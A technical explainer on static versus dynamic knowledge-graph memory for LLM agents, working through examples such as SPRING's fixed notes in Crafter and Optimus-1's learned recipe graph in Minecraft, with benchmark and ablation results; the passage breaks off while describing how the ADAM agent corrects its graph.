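# Knowledge graphs as long-term memory for LLM agents: graphs fixed in advance and graphs updated during play

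## What is a memory graph, and what makes it static or dynamic?

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. An LLM agent is a system that uses such a model to choose a series of actions toward a goal, for example in a game or on a household robot. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and these normally stay the same while the agent works. Anything the agent finds out along the way has to reach the model through its prompt. To help an agent remember things for longer than one prompt, designers therefore give it a memory outside the model.

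A memory graph records what the agent knows as a knowledge graph, which is a network of nodes joined by labelled edges. In the survey *Graphs Meet AI Agents*, Bei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) define the nodes as entities or concepts and the edges as the relationships between them. Knowledge graphs are older than LLMs, and programmers used to fill them from text with separate tools for picking out names and classifying relations. An LLM can do both jobs. In another survey, *Graph-based Agent Memory*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) judge that it does them better, because it can handle kinds of things that nobody listed beforehand. An agent can therefore now write its own graph while it acts.

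A static memory graph is filled before the agent starts and stays unchanged while the agent acts. With a dynamic graph, the agent adds facts during the task and may also remove them. Researchers have used "static" and "dynamic" for several differences at once.

### The loop that an agent runs

Yang, Zhou and colleagues describe an agent's work as five operations, which it repeats at every step t:

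1. The agent observes. It receives o_t = O(s_t, h_t, Q), where s_t is the true state of the world, h_t is the history so far and Q is the task.
2. It retrieves. A lookup in the memory M returns c_t = Retrieve(M, o_t, h_t).
3. It decides. The model takes in the observation, the retrieved material and the history, and produces an action: a_t ~ LLM(o_t, c_t, h_t). The sign ~ means that the action is a draw from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can lead to different actions.
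4. It acts, and the world moves to a new state s_{t+1} that depends on s_t and a_t.
5. It updates. The memory M becomes Update(M, o_t, a_t, r_t), where r_t is any feedback that the action brought.

The model receives only c_t, not M itself. In the prompt, c_t appears between the standing instructions and the current observation. The agent can therefore fail if the lookup doesn't return a fact it needs, even when M contains that fact.

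For example, a small house has a hall, a kitchen and a locked cellar. The agent starts in the hall and has to get into the cellar. At the first step it observes the way to the kitchen, the locked cellar door and a notice by the door saying that the iron key opens it. It then walks to the kitchen and observes an iron key on a table. To solve the task, it has to combine what it saw in the two rooms.

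### Why the prompt does not serve as lasting memory

*AriGraph* (Anokhin, Semenov and colleagues, 2024), which presents an agent for text-based games, considers keeping everything in the prompt a poor form of memory, because the agent has to go through its entire past again for every action. The paper holds this view even though it grants that models can handle millions of tokens (the word pieces in which models read text) in their context window, the largest amount of text they can take in at once.

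Suppose each step adds 200 tokens to the prompt, and the agent rereads the whole prompt at every step. After 150 steps, the limit that Anokhin and colleagues set for most of their games, the prompt has only 30,000 tokens, but the agent has read 200 × (1 + 2 + … + 150) = 2,265,000 tokens in all. A task twice as long requires reading about four times as many tokens. Discounts for repeated text lower the cost, but it still grows with the square of the number of steps.

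Long prompts can also make decisions worse. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Powered Decentralized Generative Agents with Adaptive Hierarchical Knowledge Graph for Cooperative Planning*, tested a basic agent whose only memory was a list of its own previous actions, in a version of Crafter, a simplified survival game in the style of Minecraft. As the list grew, the agent lost track of what it had done and, for example, placed several crafting tables where one was enough. It completed the first seven tasks in every episode but the last three in only 60% of them. The last three are also the hardest, with the most prerequisites, so the length of the list is probably not the whole explanation. Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *L3M+P*, expect similar trouble from a household robot that adds every event it hears about to a running report, because the report grows without limit and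 the model becomes prone to hallucination. Both groups used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so decisions may suffer less with current models, but the cost grows with any model.

A robot also has to remember on Friday what someone told it on Tuesday, after the prompt containing that information is gone.

Anokhin and colleagues compared their graph with the usual alternative memories, keeping the agent's planning and decision-making the same. A full history shows the model every past observation and action. A running summary has the model repeatedly condense the past, keeping only what seems necessary. Similarity search, the standard form of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), stores notes as separate pieces of text. A second model turns each note into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and the lookup returns the k notes closest to the current observation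 and plan. Some versions, such as the memory of the simulated characters in the Simulacra project, also score each note for how recent and important it is.

The full history works perfectly in the house but takes a lot of compute in a mansion. The running summary may omit the iron key, since an agent that passed through the kitchen before it saw the notice had no reason to think the key important. With hundreds of notes in store instead of two, a similarity search for how to get into the cellar will find the note about the hall, which mentions the cellar, but may well miss the note about the kitchen, which mentions only a table and a key. An agent could search first for the cellar and then for the iron key, and many systems do search in several rounds. A graph links the cellar directly to the key, so the lookup can go from one to the other without another query from the model.

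### The house as a graph

The unit of a knowledge graph is the triple, a single fact written as (thing, relation, thing). The two things are nodes and the relation is the labelled edge between them. In formal terms, as Yang, Zhou and colleagues put it, a knowledge graph consists of a set of entities E, a set of relation types R, and a set of triples T ⊆ E × R × E. In words, every triple picks one entity, one relation and one entity again. In its starting state the house comes to six triples:

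- (kitchen, is next to, hall)
- (cellar, is below, hall)
- (cellar, is locked, true)
- (key, opens, cellar)
- (table, is in, kitchen)
- (key, is on, table)

The third triple has a truth value where the others have a second entity. Agarwal and colleagues allow this as a separate form, (subject, property, boolean), because many useful facts about an entity don't involve another one. The order within a triple matters, since the key opens the cellar but not the reverse. "Is next to" holds in both directions, so a designer must either store it twice or have the lookup read it both ways.

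Retrieval from such a graph usually starts at one or more nodes and moves outwards along the edges. Starting from the cellar, the first round collects the three triples that contain the cellar, which lead to the hall and the key. The second round adds that the kitchen is next to the hall and that the key is on the table. The third finds that the table is in the kitchen. A search that stops after two rounds therefore returns the table the key is on, but not the room the table is in. For this reason, systems set the depth of the search as a parameter. The search of Anokhin and colleagues has parameters for both depth and breadth. It also picks its starting triples by similarity, and graph lookup and similarity search are often combined in this way.

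Some researchers use the word "graph" much more loosely. Yang, Zhou and colleagues count a plain list of events as a chain-shaped graph, and a similarity store as a graph with a weighted edge between every pair of notes. This is mathematically correct, but it makes every memory a graph, so we can't ask whether graphs work better than other memories. That question makes sense only for graphs whose edges carry definite relations.

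### What the agent can see, and what it remembers

The six triples describe the house as known to someone who has walked through all of it, which the agent in the hall has not done. After its first observation, the agent can write four of them, but it doesn't yet know about the table or where the key is. This is called partial observability, meaning that an agent sees only part of its world at any moment. The standard mathematical model is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent receives the observation o_t instead of the true state s_t. Yang, Chen and colleagues use a version for several agents, each with its own observations and messages from the others.

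Under partial observability, a graph can lack facts that the agent has not come across. It can also contain outdated edges, which are facts that were once true but no longer are. For example, if someone pockets the key while the agent is back in the hall, (key, is on, table) stays in the graph but is false. A plain set of triples also cannot express a guess, because each triple is either present or absent. *GAVEL* (2026), a planning system for robots, keeps a probability distribution over the places where an unseen object might be, and uses it to estimate how long a plan will take and to decide the order of tasks. In the house, such a system could rate the kitchen as a more likely place for a key than the locked cellar before the agent has looked in either.

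Researchers borrowed the names for the parts of an agent's memory from psychology. Semantic memory stores general facts without recording when or where the agent learned them. Episodic memory stores particular past observations and actions. Working memory is the information in the prompt for the current decision. In the house, (key, is on, table) belongs to semantic memory, and the record "step 2: entered the kitchen, saw a table with an iron key on it" belongs to episodic memory. The episodic record is longer but keeps details that the triple omits, such as the key being iron. Anokhin and colleagues store both and link each observation to the triples extracted from it, so the agent can trace a fact back to the observation it came from. Their working memory holds the goal, the current observation, the last few observations and actions, the plan, and anything retrieved from semantic and episodic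 memory.

The borrowed names don't always mean the same thing. In another survey, *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) complain about "loosely defined memory terminologies", and "semantic" is a good example. Yang, Zhou and colleagues illustrate semantic memory with the fact that Paris is the capital of France. Yang, Chen and colleagues use it to store the rules for crafting tools in their game. Anokhin and colleagues' agent stores the current location of a key in its semantic graph, and that location may be wrong one step later. Semantic memory is therefore not always permanent, although the examples in surveys tend to suggest that it is.

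### Three questions behind the word "static"

Yang, Chen and colleagues built DAMCS, a system that lets several agents cooperate in Crafter. The agents build and update a graph as they play. Yang, Chen and colleagues contrast this with SPRING (Wu, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2023), an agent that plays Crafter alone, and write that its "graph is static".

The two graphs have little in common. The graph in SPRING is a fixed procedure for reasoning. Its nodes are nine questions, such as what the player's last action was and whether it succeeded, and its edges give the order in which the model has to answer them. What SPRING knows about the game is in a separate piece of plain text. The graph in DAMCS is a growing record whose nodes are the agent's experiences, grouped under the goals it was pursuing. Neither is a graph of facts like the one of the house. It is more useful to compare memories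 by what they contain, when someone writes them, and how the agent reads them.

A memory graph can store rules, present state or history. Rules hold throughout a world, such as that the iron key opens the cellar or that the kitchen is next to the hall. State holds only for now, such as where the key is and that the door is locked. The table's position is a rule if nobody in this world can move furniture, and state otherwise. History is the record of what happened, and a system has to decide whether to keep it whenever a fact changes. If the agent takes the key and deletes (key, is on, table), the graph is correct again but no longer records that the key was ever there. Yang, Zhou and colleagues describe Graphiti, a software library that keeps this history. It stores the period for which each fact held and the time at which the system recorded it, and it marks contradicted facts as expired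 instead of erasing them.

A memory graph can be written before play, between episodes or during play. Yang, Zhou and colleagues formally distinguish writing before play from writing during play. Construction turns existing material D into an initial graph G_0, while an update takes the graph G_t and the latest observation, action and feedback and produces G_{t+1}. *EvoGraph-Mem* (2026), for example, writes between episodes. It stores lessons from past tasks, which it calls insights, and revises them only when a task is over. An LLM then decides whether to keep each insight the agent had looked up, archive it as wrong or harmful, or replace it with a corrected version. *NeSyFS* (2026) writes during play. After every observation, an LLM compares the new triples with the stored ones about the same objects and replaces any stored ones that are outdated. The boundary between episodes is clear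 in a game but much less clear for a robot that serves in one home for months, so for such a robot "between episodes" and "during play" may mean the same thing.

To read the graph, a system can put all of it in the prompt at every step (full-graph prompting) or look up the relevant part. Using the whole graph makes sense for the house, since its six triples take up only a line or two. NeSyFS looks up the triples relevant to the task, and most recent systems do something similar. Hu and colleagues add that some agents consult their memory once, at the start of a task, and others at every step. A newer approach leaves the search to the agent. In *Knowledge Graphs as Files* (2026), the graph is a set of ordinary files, which the agent searches with text-search commands and with short programs it writes to follow relations and filter the results.

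These choices are largely independent of one another. An agent can rewrite its graph at every step and still paste all of it into every prompt, and it can search a graph that never changes. This explains how researchers can disagree about the same system. Optimus-1, a Minecraft agent from Li, Xie and colleagues (2024), stores crafting recipes as a graph. Yang, Zhou and colleagues use it as an example of static knowledge. Yang, Chen and colleagues call the SPRING graph static but, in that passage, do not say the same of Optimus-1. Li, Xie and colleagues report that the graph starts out empty and fills up as the agent explores. These accounts are consistent because the recipes never change, which makes the content static, but the agent collects them itself in practice runs.

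| System | Content | Time of writing | Way of reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPRING, from Wu and colleagues | Rules, as plain text, with a fixed order of questions | Before play | All of the text in every prompt |
| Optimus-1, from Li and colleagues | Rules, as a recipe graph; history, as a pool of past attempts | Between episodes; the pool also grows during tasks | Lookup of the recipes and cases that fit the task |
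| *EvoGraph-Mem* | Lessons from past tasks | After each task | Lookup |
| AriGraph, from Anokhin and colleagues | Present state and layout of the world; history, as past observations | Every step of play | Lookup |
| *NeSyFS* | Present state of objects | Every step of play | Lookup by task |
| L3M+P, from Agarwal and colleagues | Present state of a household; rules of action | Rules before play; state whenever news arrives | Lookup of state, with the rules in full |
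| DAMCS, from Yang, Chen and colleagues | History, as experiences under goals; rules of crafting | Rules before play, by hand; history at every step | Summary at the latest goal, with rules as feedback on possible actions |

Several systems called dynamic also have a fixed part. In DAMCS, the designers programmed the crafting tree by hand, and the agents use it constantly, for example to look up that a table takes two pieces of wood when they decide to place one. Yang, Chen and colleagues credit much of the agent's speed to this kind of feedback and to its retrieval of relevant memories, so some of the advantage of their "adaptive" memory may come from the part that doesn't change. L3M+P needs a file that lists every kind of fact and every action that can occur in the household, which Agarwal and colleagues consider reasonable because someone has to write it only once. Before an update from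 speech enters the graph, a program checks it against the file and returns it to the LLM if it breaks the rules, so a muddled triple such as (kitchen, is on, key) would not get in. GAVEL also combines a graph of the surroundings with fixed rules about what each action does.

AriGraph comes closest to having no fixed part, since its agent starts each game with an empty graph. But the LLM still has knowledge from training, which Yang, Zhou and colleagues count as a form of knowledge memory inside the model's weights. The agent in the hall does not need a triple to know that keys open locks. How much of the game this knowledge covers depends on the game world. Wu and colleagues had an LLM extract the rules of Crafter from the paper that introduced it because the game came out after their models' training cut-off.

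All this makes it hard to test whether updating is worth the effort. A fair test would give every agent the same graph and the same way of reading it, but update the graph for only half of them. Comparing DAMCS with SPRING would change the content and the way of reading as well as the updating. Agarwal and colleagues came close to a fair test by giving one agent in their simulated household the complete starting graph and no later updates. In the house with the cellar, that agent would still look for the key on the kitchen table after someone had moved it.

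## How does an agent plan from knowledge fixed before play?

An agent with a fixed graph can make mistakes after someone moves a key, but a game's rules, such as which materials make a tool, stay the same throughout play. The agent can therefore read the rules once and rely on them. SPRING, the Crafter agent that Wu and colleagues built in 2023, is a clear early example. It played without any practice, using the rules in the game's research paper. Its model, GPT-4, is long out of date, so its scores are now only of historical interest.

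### Crafter and its technology tree

In Crafter, which Hafner introduced in *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (2021), the player walks around a 64 × 64 grid with grassland, lakes, mountains and caves. It sees only up to four squares to the west and east and three to the north and south. It has to keep up its health, food, water and rest, cope with zombies and skeletons, and gather materials for tools. Every game takes place in a new random world.

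The game has 17 actions and 22 achievements, which range from drinking water to collecting a diamond. The player earns one point the first time it unlocks each achievement in a game, and gains or loses a tenth of a point whenever its health goes up or down. The total reward is roughly the number of achievements the player unlocks.

Many achievements depend on others. A diamond requires an iron pickaxe, which requires wood, coal, iron, a table and a furnace. The furnace requires stone, stone requires a wood pickaxe, and the wood pickaxe requires a table and wood. Game designers call this structure a technology tree. It would be easy to write as a knowledge graph, with triples such as (wood pickaxe, requires, table), and Optimus-1 collects such a graph for Minecraft. SPRING has only plain text, so the label "static knowledge graph" fits it loosely at best.

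### From a research paper to a set of notes

Wu and colleagues started from the LaTeX source of Hafner's paper, the text file that produces the typeset version. The paper was too long for most models of the time, so they split it into paragraphs and had an LLM process each one separately.

1. The LLM answered two questions about each paragraph: whether it would help a player succeed, and whether it contained game mechanics or strategies. A single yes was enough to keep the paragraph.
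2. For each paragraph that remained, the LLM answered four further questions. They asked for all helpful information, for the objects to seek or avoid, for the objectives with their requirements, and for the actions with their requirements.
3. The LLM merged the answers to each question and removed duplicates. The four merged answers together became the notes, which Wu and colleagues call the context C.

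The notes then stayed the same throughout every game. The sorting is still useful even though today's models could read the whole paper at once, because most of the paper is about other things, such as the training of the agents that Hafner compared.

### Nine questions at every step

GPT-4 received the game as text from a separate program, which recognised the pictures on the screen and turned them into lines such as "tree 2 steps to your east", together with the player's status and inventory. The program listed only the nearest object of each kind, and Wu and colleagues switched off its object detection at night, when the screen is too dark to read reliably.

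At each step the model then answered nine questions, here slightly shortened:

1. Which objects are in view, and what does each provide and require?
2. What was the player's last action?
3. For each object, does the player meet the requirements?
4. Did the last action succeed, and if not, why?
5. What are the top three sub-tasks, and how important is each?
6. What does the top sub-task require, and what should the player do first?
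7. What are the top five actions, and what does each require?
8. For each of these actions, does the player meet the requirements?
9. Which executable action is best?

Some of these questions depend on the answers to others. The model can't check the requirements of the top five actions before it has chosen them, so an edge runs from question 7 to question 8. The questions and edges form a directed acyclic graph (DAG), which means that each edge points one way and following the edges never leads back to the starting question. If two questions each needed the other's answer, the program couldn't answer either one.

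Every DAG has at least one topological order, a list of all its nodes in which each node comes after everything it depends on. Often there are several. In Wu and colleagues' sample game, the answer to question 4 comes after the answer to question 8, which is fine as long as no question in between depends on it. The technology tree also has topological orders. For a diamond, one begins with wood, table, wood pickaxe and stone, and all of them end with the iron pickaxe and the diamond. A program that had the tree as a graph could compute such an order, but in SPRING the model has to work it out from the notes.

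For each question q_v at step t, the model computes

A_v = LLM(C, d_{t−1}, d_t, {A_u : u → v}, q_v)

where C is the notes, d_{t−1} and d_t are the descriptions of the last two screens, and the A_u are the answers to the questions with an edge leading directly to q_v. The model doesn't see the other answers. A simple text match turns the last answer into one of the 17 actions. If no action name matches, the agent takes "Do", the general action for interacting with whatever is in front of it.

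At one point in the sample game, the player has an empty inventory, with a tree two steps to the east, a cow behind it and some stone further off. GPT-4 ranks collecting wood first, a wood pickaxe second and meat third. The five actions it lists are to move east, move east again, chop the tree, place a table and make the pickaxe. It checks the requirements, finds that it can only move for now, and moves east. One step later it is facing the tree and chops it.

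This five-action plan is sensible, but the agent carries out only the first action and discards the rest. At the next step it makes a new plan from the same notes and two slightly newer screens. Replanning at every step was also expensive. A game could take up to 500 steps, or 4,500 queries, and Wu and colleagues put the cost at up to $270 per game at October 2023 prices.

### What SPRING scored

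Wu and colleagues ran five trials and compared the results with published figures for human experts and for reinforcement learning (RL) agents, which learn from reward by trial and error. The best RL agent was DreamerV3, trained for a million steps.

| Player | Score | Reward | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 50.5% | 14.3 ± 2.3 | (several hours of practice) |
| SPRING with GPT-4 | 27.3% | 12.3 ± 0.7 | 0 |
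| DreamerV3 | 14.5% | 11.7 ± 1.9 | 1 million |

SPRING's score is almost twice that of DreamerV3, but its reward is only 5% higher. The formula that Hafner chose for the score explains part of this difference:

S = exp( (1/22) · Σ ln(1 + s_i) ) − 1

Here s_i is the percentage of games in which the player unlocked achievement i. The score is a geometric mean, with 1 added to each rate so that a single zero doesn't make the whole product zero. It favours unlocking many achievements some of the time over unlocking a few reliably. Suppose one agent unlocks the same eleven achievements in every game and no others, while another unlocks each of the 22 in half of its games. Both average eleven achievements per game, but the first scores about 9% and the second 50%. Hafner wanted this effect because going from never finding a diamond to finding one in a hundred games is real progress, while collecting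 wood in 95% of games instead of 90% is not. SPRING did well on hard achievements, making stone tools and collecting iron more than ten times as often as the RL agents did.

The rest of the gap overstates SPRING's advantage. Under Hafner's rules, an RL agent's success rates count every game in its million steps of training, including the early ones it plays badly, while SPRING had no such beginner phase. Reward is the fairer comparison because Hafner measured it over only the last 100,000 steps of training, and on reward the two agents are within each other's margin of error. DreamerV3 also had to learn from images and reward alone, whereas SPRING had a text description of the screen and a paper about the game. It is still striking that SPRING, by reading, reached about the same reward as DreamerV3 did after a million steps of practice.

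### Which parts did the work

Wu and colleagues then removed or replaced parts of the system, again with five trials each.

| Version | Reward |
|---|---|
| Full notes, nine questions linked by the graph | 12.3 ± 0.7 |
| Notes without the rule that a wood pickaxe needs a table | 9.4 ± 1.8 |
| Notes on the actions and their requirements only | 8.2 ± 0.2 |
| No notes | 0.5 ± 0.2 |
| Full notes, but "Let's think step by step" instead of the nine questions | 7.3 ± 4.4 |
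| Full notes, nine questions as a plain list without the graph | 4.3 ± 3.9 |
| Full notes, only the last question | 2.4 ± 1.3 |
| Full notes and question graph, with GPT-3.5 instead of GPT-4 | 3.3 ± 2.9 |

Without notes, the agent did worse than one choosing actions at random, which gets a reward of 2.1. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the game being new to GPT-4. But the notes also contained the list of possible actions, and in question 7 the model must choose only from that list. Some of the drop may therefore come from the model not knowing what its actions were called. The version with only the action descriptions is more informative, as it got two thirds of the full reward from a short list of requirements.

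The rows with full notes range from 2.4 to 12.3, even though they use the same knowledge. When all nine questions were in one list, GPT-4 often failed to use its own earlier answers. It might state that stone requires a wood pickaxe, then not apply this when choosing an action. With the graph, each prompt contained only the answers relevant to the current question. The spread between trials also fell from 3.9 to 0.7, although five trials give only a rough estimate of spread. GPT-3.5 benefited little from the same notes and questions, which Wu and colleagues attribute to its weakness at following detailed instructions.

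The deleted rule shows how the agent copes with an error in its source. Eleven later achievements depend on the wood pickaxe, and the agent kept trying to make one without a table. After some failures it tried other things and eventually guessed what was missing. The delay reduced its reward by about a quarter. The agent could not add the discovery to its notes, so it would have had to guess again in the next game.

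### What the notes left out

SPRING never placed a stone, which is one of the easier of the 22 achievements. Human experts did it in 90% of their games, and DreamerV2, an older RL agent, in 29%. By the score formula, placing a stone in every game would have raised SPRING's score from 27.3% to about 34%. Wu and colleagues explain that Hafner's paper did not discuss placing stones as beneficial, but it does describe an agent that blocked arrows with stones and closed its cave entrances with them at night. The description is in a passage about a trained agent's behaviour, so the LLM may have dropped it when making the notes, or GPT-4 may not have acted on it. In either case, the agent had no way to notice the gap, since it didn't receive the reward and kept no record of what it had achieved.

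Other gaps come from the paper itself. Hafner's table of actions gives no quantities, so it lists only "wood in inventory" as the requirement for placing a table. An agent with too little wood finds out when the action has no effect, and two steps later that evidence has dropped out of its prompt. The paper also says that using "Do" on a material requires the "necessary tool", without saying which tool goes with which material. This may be why GPT-4 became confused early in the sample game. It wrote that the player needed a wood pickaxe to chop down a tree and needed wood to make the pickaxe, a cycle that would make both impossible to get. One step later it answered, correctly, that collecting wood takes no tool. A program that stored the rules as a graph could have detected the cycle, but with plain notes the model can read the same rule differently from one step to the next.

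The largest gap in knowledge fixed before play is the layout of the map, which no paper could supply because each game has a new one. Hafner points out that a player needs to remember where the lakes and hunting grounds are, and which areas it has already searched for iron and diamonds. SPRING saw only the last two screens, so it had no record of a lake it had left ten steps earlier. An agent has to learn where things are during play, as in DAMCS.

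### Does a written manual still help?

*Subgoal Graph-Augmented Planning for LLM-Guided Open-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still listed SPRING's score of 27.3% and reward of 12.3 as the best earlier result among LLM-based methods. Newer models are mostly tested on Crafter through *BALROG* (2024), a suite of six games for LLM agents. BALROG reports the percentage of the 22 achievements unlocked, so its figures aren't comparable with SPRING's score. On that measure, SPRING's reward of 12.3 would be roughly 56%.

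When BALROG came out, GPT-4o led the field overall and scored 33% on Crafter, according to The Decoder's *AI models stumble in complex game tests, scoring low across the board*. *AutoMem* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites BALROG leaderboard scores of 57.3% for Gemini 3 Pro, 55.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 49.5% for Claude Opus 4.5. With a plain prompt, these much stronger models did about as well as GPT-4 did with nine questions per step. The set-ups differ too much for a ranking, and stronger models have come out since, but the comparison suggests that the knowledge and structure around a model can raise its score as much as several generations of model progress.

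Memory during play can make a similar difference. Wu, Zhu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-32B, a much weaker open model, a folder of files for its own notes during each game. The model unlocked 19.6% of the achievements with only its 16 most recent observations and 25.0% with the files. It reached 47.3% after a stronger model repeatedly rewrote the prompts and the layout of the files, and 51.4% after extra training in using memory. The rewriting covered instructions as well as memory, so the files alone don't explain the whole gain.

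Training can also put the knowledge into the model's weights. *ZeroHero* (Sorokin, Volovikova and colleagues, 2026) trained a model with 5 million parameters on about 21,000 decisions that Qwen3.8-27B, a model thousands of times larger, had made in a text version of Crafter. The small model then practised by itself. After four to six million steps it passed the larger model's 12 achievements per game, and it ended at 14.3 on its training games. It needed no manual, but it did need the exploration that SPRING had avoided.

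None of this shows whether instructions still matter, because every model on BALROG receives them. Epoch AI's *BALROG* page says each prompt contains a description of the valid actions, instructions for the game and the current observation. Measuring the effect of a manual requires testing models without it.

*Witness* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests how much a manual helps on new puzzles in which the player draws a path across a grid and has to discover which paths the hidden rules allow. Some runs included the true rules, and others included a text of the same length that explained the controls and gave general advice. The score combines the levels solved with the number of actions taken, relative to human players. Claude Opus 5 scored 59.9 without extra text, 63.6 with the general advice and 97.8 with the rules, and with the rules it solved all five test levels in all 40 runs. Qwen3.8-27B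 scored 8.0, 9.1 and 10.1 in the same three conditions. A manual thus still helps a strong model a great deal when the rules are unfamiliar, but it does little for a model that can't apply them. GPT-3.5 had the same trouble with SPRING's notes. In Crafter, a manual probably matters less than it did in 2023, since the game has been public for years and newer models are likely to have seen it in training.

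Strong models can also work out rules for themselves if they can retain what they learn. The games in ARC-AGI-3 come without instructions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. It scored 99.9%, despite a lower reasoning effort, in a set-up that preserved its reasoning between requests and condensed long histories.

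However, an agent that has the complete rules can still lack a good strategy. Epoch AI gave Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 the rulebook, card database and map for the card game Earthborne Rangers, and encouraged them to take notes over 30 playthroughs. All three stayed far below the expert human score of 20 out of 21, and none improved with practice.

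## Can an agent learn the rules of its world as a graph?

When Wu and colleagues deleted a rule from SPRING's notes, the agent eventually guessed it during play but had nowhere to record it. An agent that keeps its rules in a graph can add the rules it finds during practice and plan from the graph in later tasks. The graph is learned between episodes and holds the same kind of rules as SPRING's notes, but at least some of them come from the agent's own attempts.

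Much of the research on this design uses Minecraft, whose technology tree is like Crafter's but with many more objects. Li and colleagues tested their Minecraft agent, Optimus-1, with and without its graph. The agent plans with GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023 that can read images. It acts through STEVE-1, a smaller model that turns a short instruction and the current screen into mouse and keyboard actions.

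### How Optimus-1 fills its graph

The nodes of the graph are objects, and an edge (u, v) means that the player can use object u to get object v. For example, edges run from the stick and the cobblestone to the stone sword, and from the iron pickaxe to the diamond, because the player needs an iron pickaxe to mine diamonds. A graph with 851 objects takes up less than a megabyte. Adding M nodes and N edges takes M + N operations, because the rest of the graph doesn't change.

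Practice has two phases. In the first, free exploration, the agent gets a random task, random materials and a random starting place. For the task of crafting a wooden pickaxe, it might receive three planks and two sticks. Only STEVE-1 is active in this phase. If the game reports success, the agent adds {3 planks, 2 sticks → wooden pickaxe} to the graph. If the materials are wrong, the attempt fails and the agent learns no recipe, but it still saves a record of the attempt in a separate pool of past experience. Several copies of the agent practise at once and add to the same memory.

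Teacher guidance is for longer tasks that the agent is unlikely to complete by luck. Li and colleagues picked five tasks from each of seven groups, excluding the tasks in their test. A script collected the recipes from the Minecraft Wiki and sorted them. GPT-4 then turned them into a plan, and the agent carried it out.

Optimus-1 doesn't discover all of its rules. Some come from a website, and in free exploration it may start with exactly the materials that the recipe calls for. *Experience-based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) criticises it for both.

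### From a stone sword to a list of sub-goals

Suppose the task is to craft a stone sword from an empty inventory. These are the recipes that matter:

| Object | Uses up | Also needs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 planks | 1 log | |
| 4 sticks | 2 planks | |
| Crafting table | 4 planks | |
| Wooden pickaxe | 3 planks, 2 sticks | Crafting table |
| Cobblestone | | Wooden pickaxe |
| Stone sword | 1 stick, 2 cobblestones | Crafting table |

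The lookup starts at the stone sword and follows the edges backwards until it reaches the log, which needs nothing else. This gives a subgraph of seven nodes. One topological order is log, planks, stick, crafting table, wooden pickaxe, cobblestone, stone sword.

To find the quantities, a program can go through this order from the end, so that it knows the total demand for an object before it counts the ingredients. For materials that crafting uses up, the rule is

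n(u) = Σ_v q(u, v) · ⌈n(v) / y(v)⌉

Here n(u) is the number of u the plan needs, q(u, v) is the number of u that one round of crafting v uses up, and y(v) is the number of v that one round produces. The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. Tools don't get used up here, so one of each is enough.

The sword needs one stick and the pickaxe two, which makes three, and one round of crafting gives four. The crafting table takes four planks, the pickaxe three and the sticks two, which makes nine. Nine planks require three logs. The sub-goals are therefore:

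1. Chop 3 logs.
2. Craft 12 planks.
3. Craft 4 sticks.
4. Craft a crafting table.
5. Craft a wooden pickaxe.
6. Mine 2 cobblestones.
7. Craft the stone sword.

An agent that forgot the planks in the sticks would chop only two logs and end up one plank short.

In Optimus-1, GPT-4V receives the sorted list and the current screen, and writes the whole plan at once. It needs the screen because the graph doesn't include the agent's surroundings. For example, an agent that starts in a cave has to get out before it can chop a tree. While STEVE-1 carries out the plan, GPT-4V compares the screen at regular intervals with similar cases from the pool of past experience, and triggers a new plan if the agent is stuck.

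### What the graph was worth

Li and colleagues removed parts of the memory and tested each version on 18 tasks, with at least 30 runs per task. The figures are success rates in percent.

| Version | Wood | Stone | Iron | Gold | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph and past experience | 97.5 | 94.3 | 53.3 | 11.5 | 9.6 |
| Without the graph | 73.5 | 64.2 | 24.2 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| Without past experience | 92.4 | 69.6 | 38.3 | 3.5 | 2.4 |
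| Without either | 55.0 | 47.4 | 18.1 | 2.1 | 1.1 |

Removing the graph lowered performance by 20 percentage points on average, and removing the past experience lowered it by 12. The gap between these losses was largest on the wood tasks, where an agent with the right recipes rarely needs anything more. On the gold and diamond tasks the two losses were about equal, and having both memories helped far more than expected from the gain each gave alone. A diamond task has about 15 sub-goals, so the agent needs the right plan and has to recover when something goes wrong.

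Past failures were nearly as useful as past successes. On the diamond tasks, the agent reached 3.3% with no stored cases, 6.4% with only failures, 7.9% with only successes and 9.6% with both. The 3.3% appears to come from the same set-up as the 2.4% in the table. On stone tasks, the two measurements differ by almost ten points, so small differences in these results mean little.

Li and colleagues also tested how the agent improved with practice. They started with an empty memory and ran four rounds, each with 150 tasks of free exploration and 10 of teacher guidance. Success on the same groups of tasks kept rising, although they show this only as a curve. The graph and the pool of experience grew together, so the curve doesn't show how much each contributed to the gain.

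Also, no version of Optimus-1 received all the recipes at the start, so the ablation shows that recipes help but not that the agent had to learn them. *StructAgent* (2026) uses an easier method in ordinary Minecraft, building its graph of 613 items and 848 edges before play begins, mainly from the game's own recipe data. A program also works out a plan for every craftable item in advance. The agent looks up the plan by the item's name, without calling an LLM, and drops the steps that its inventory already covers. Learning recipes through play is worthwhile when no such data exists or when the data doesn't match the game.

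### Finding the mistakes in a rule graph

An agent without a recipe file can ask an LLM to guess the rules. Lee and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, and got a poor graph. The model named the right ingredients for 23% of 75 items, and also gave the right quantities for 8%. Some of the items it named don't exist in Minecraft, and 23% of all the items depended on a nonexistent one. A larger model would probably do better with ordinary recipes, but even a strong model starts out wrong if somebody has changed the recipes.

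Telling the model about its mistake often didn't help. For example, Qwen had guessed that an iron nugget takes iron ore and a crafting table, when it takes an iron ingot. Lee and colleagues showed it the failed attempt and the correct recipes for three similar items, and it gave the same answer. They therefore stopped relying on the model to correct its mistakes.

An earlier agent, from Yu and Lu (2024), in *ADAM*, corrects its graph with controlled experiments. The names of its actions are hidden behind letters, so it can't guess from a name what an action does. For each action:

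1. The agent starts with every item it has come across so far, performs the action, and records which items disappear and which appear. It repeats this several times.
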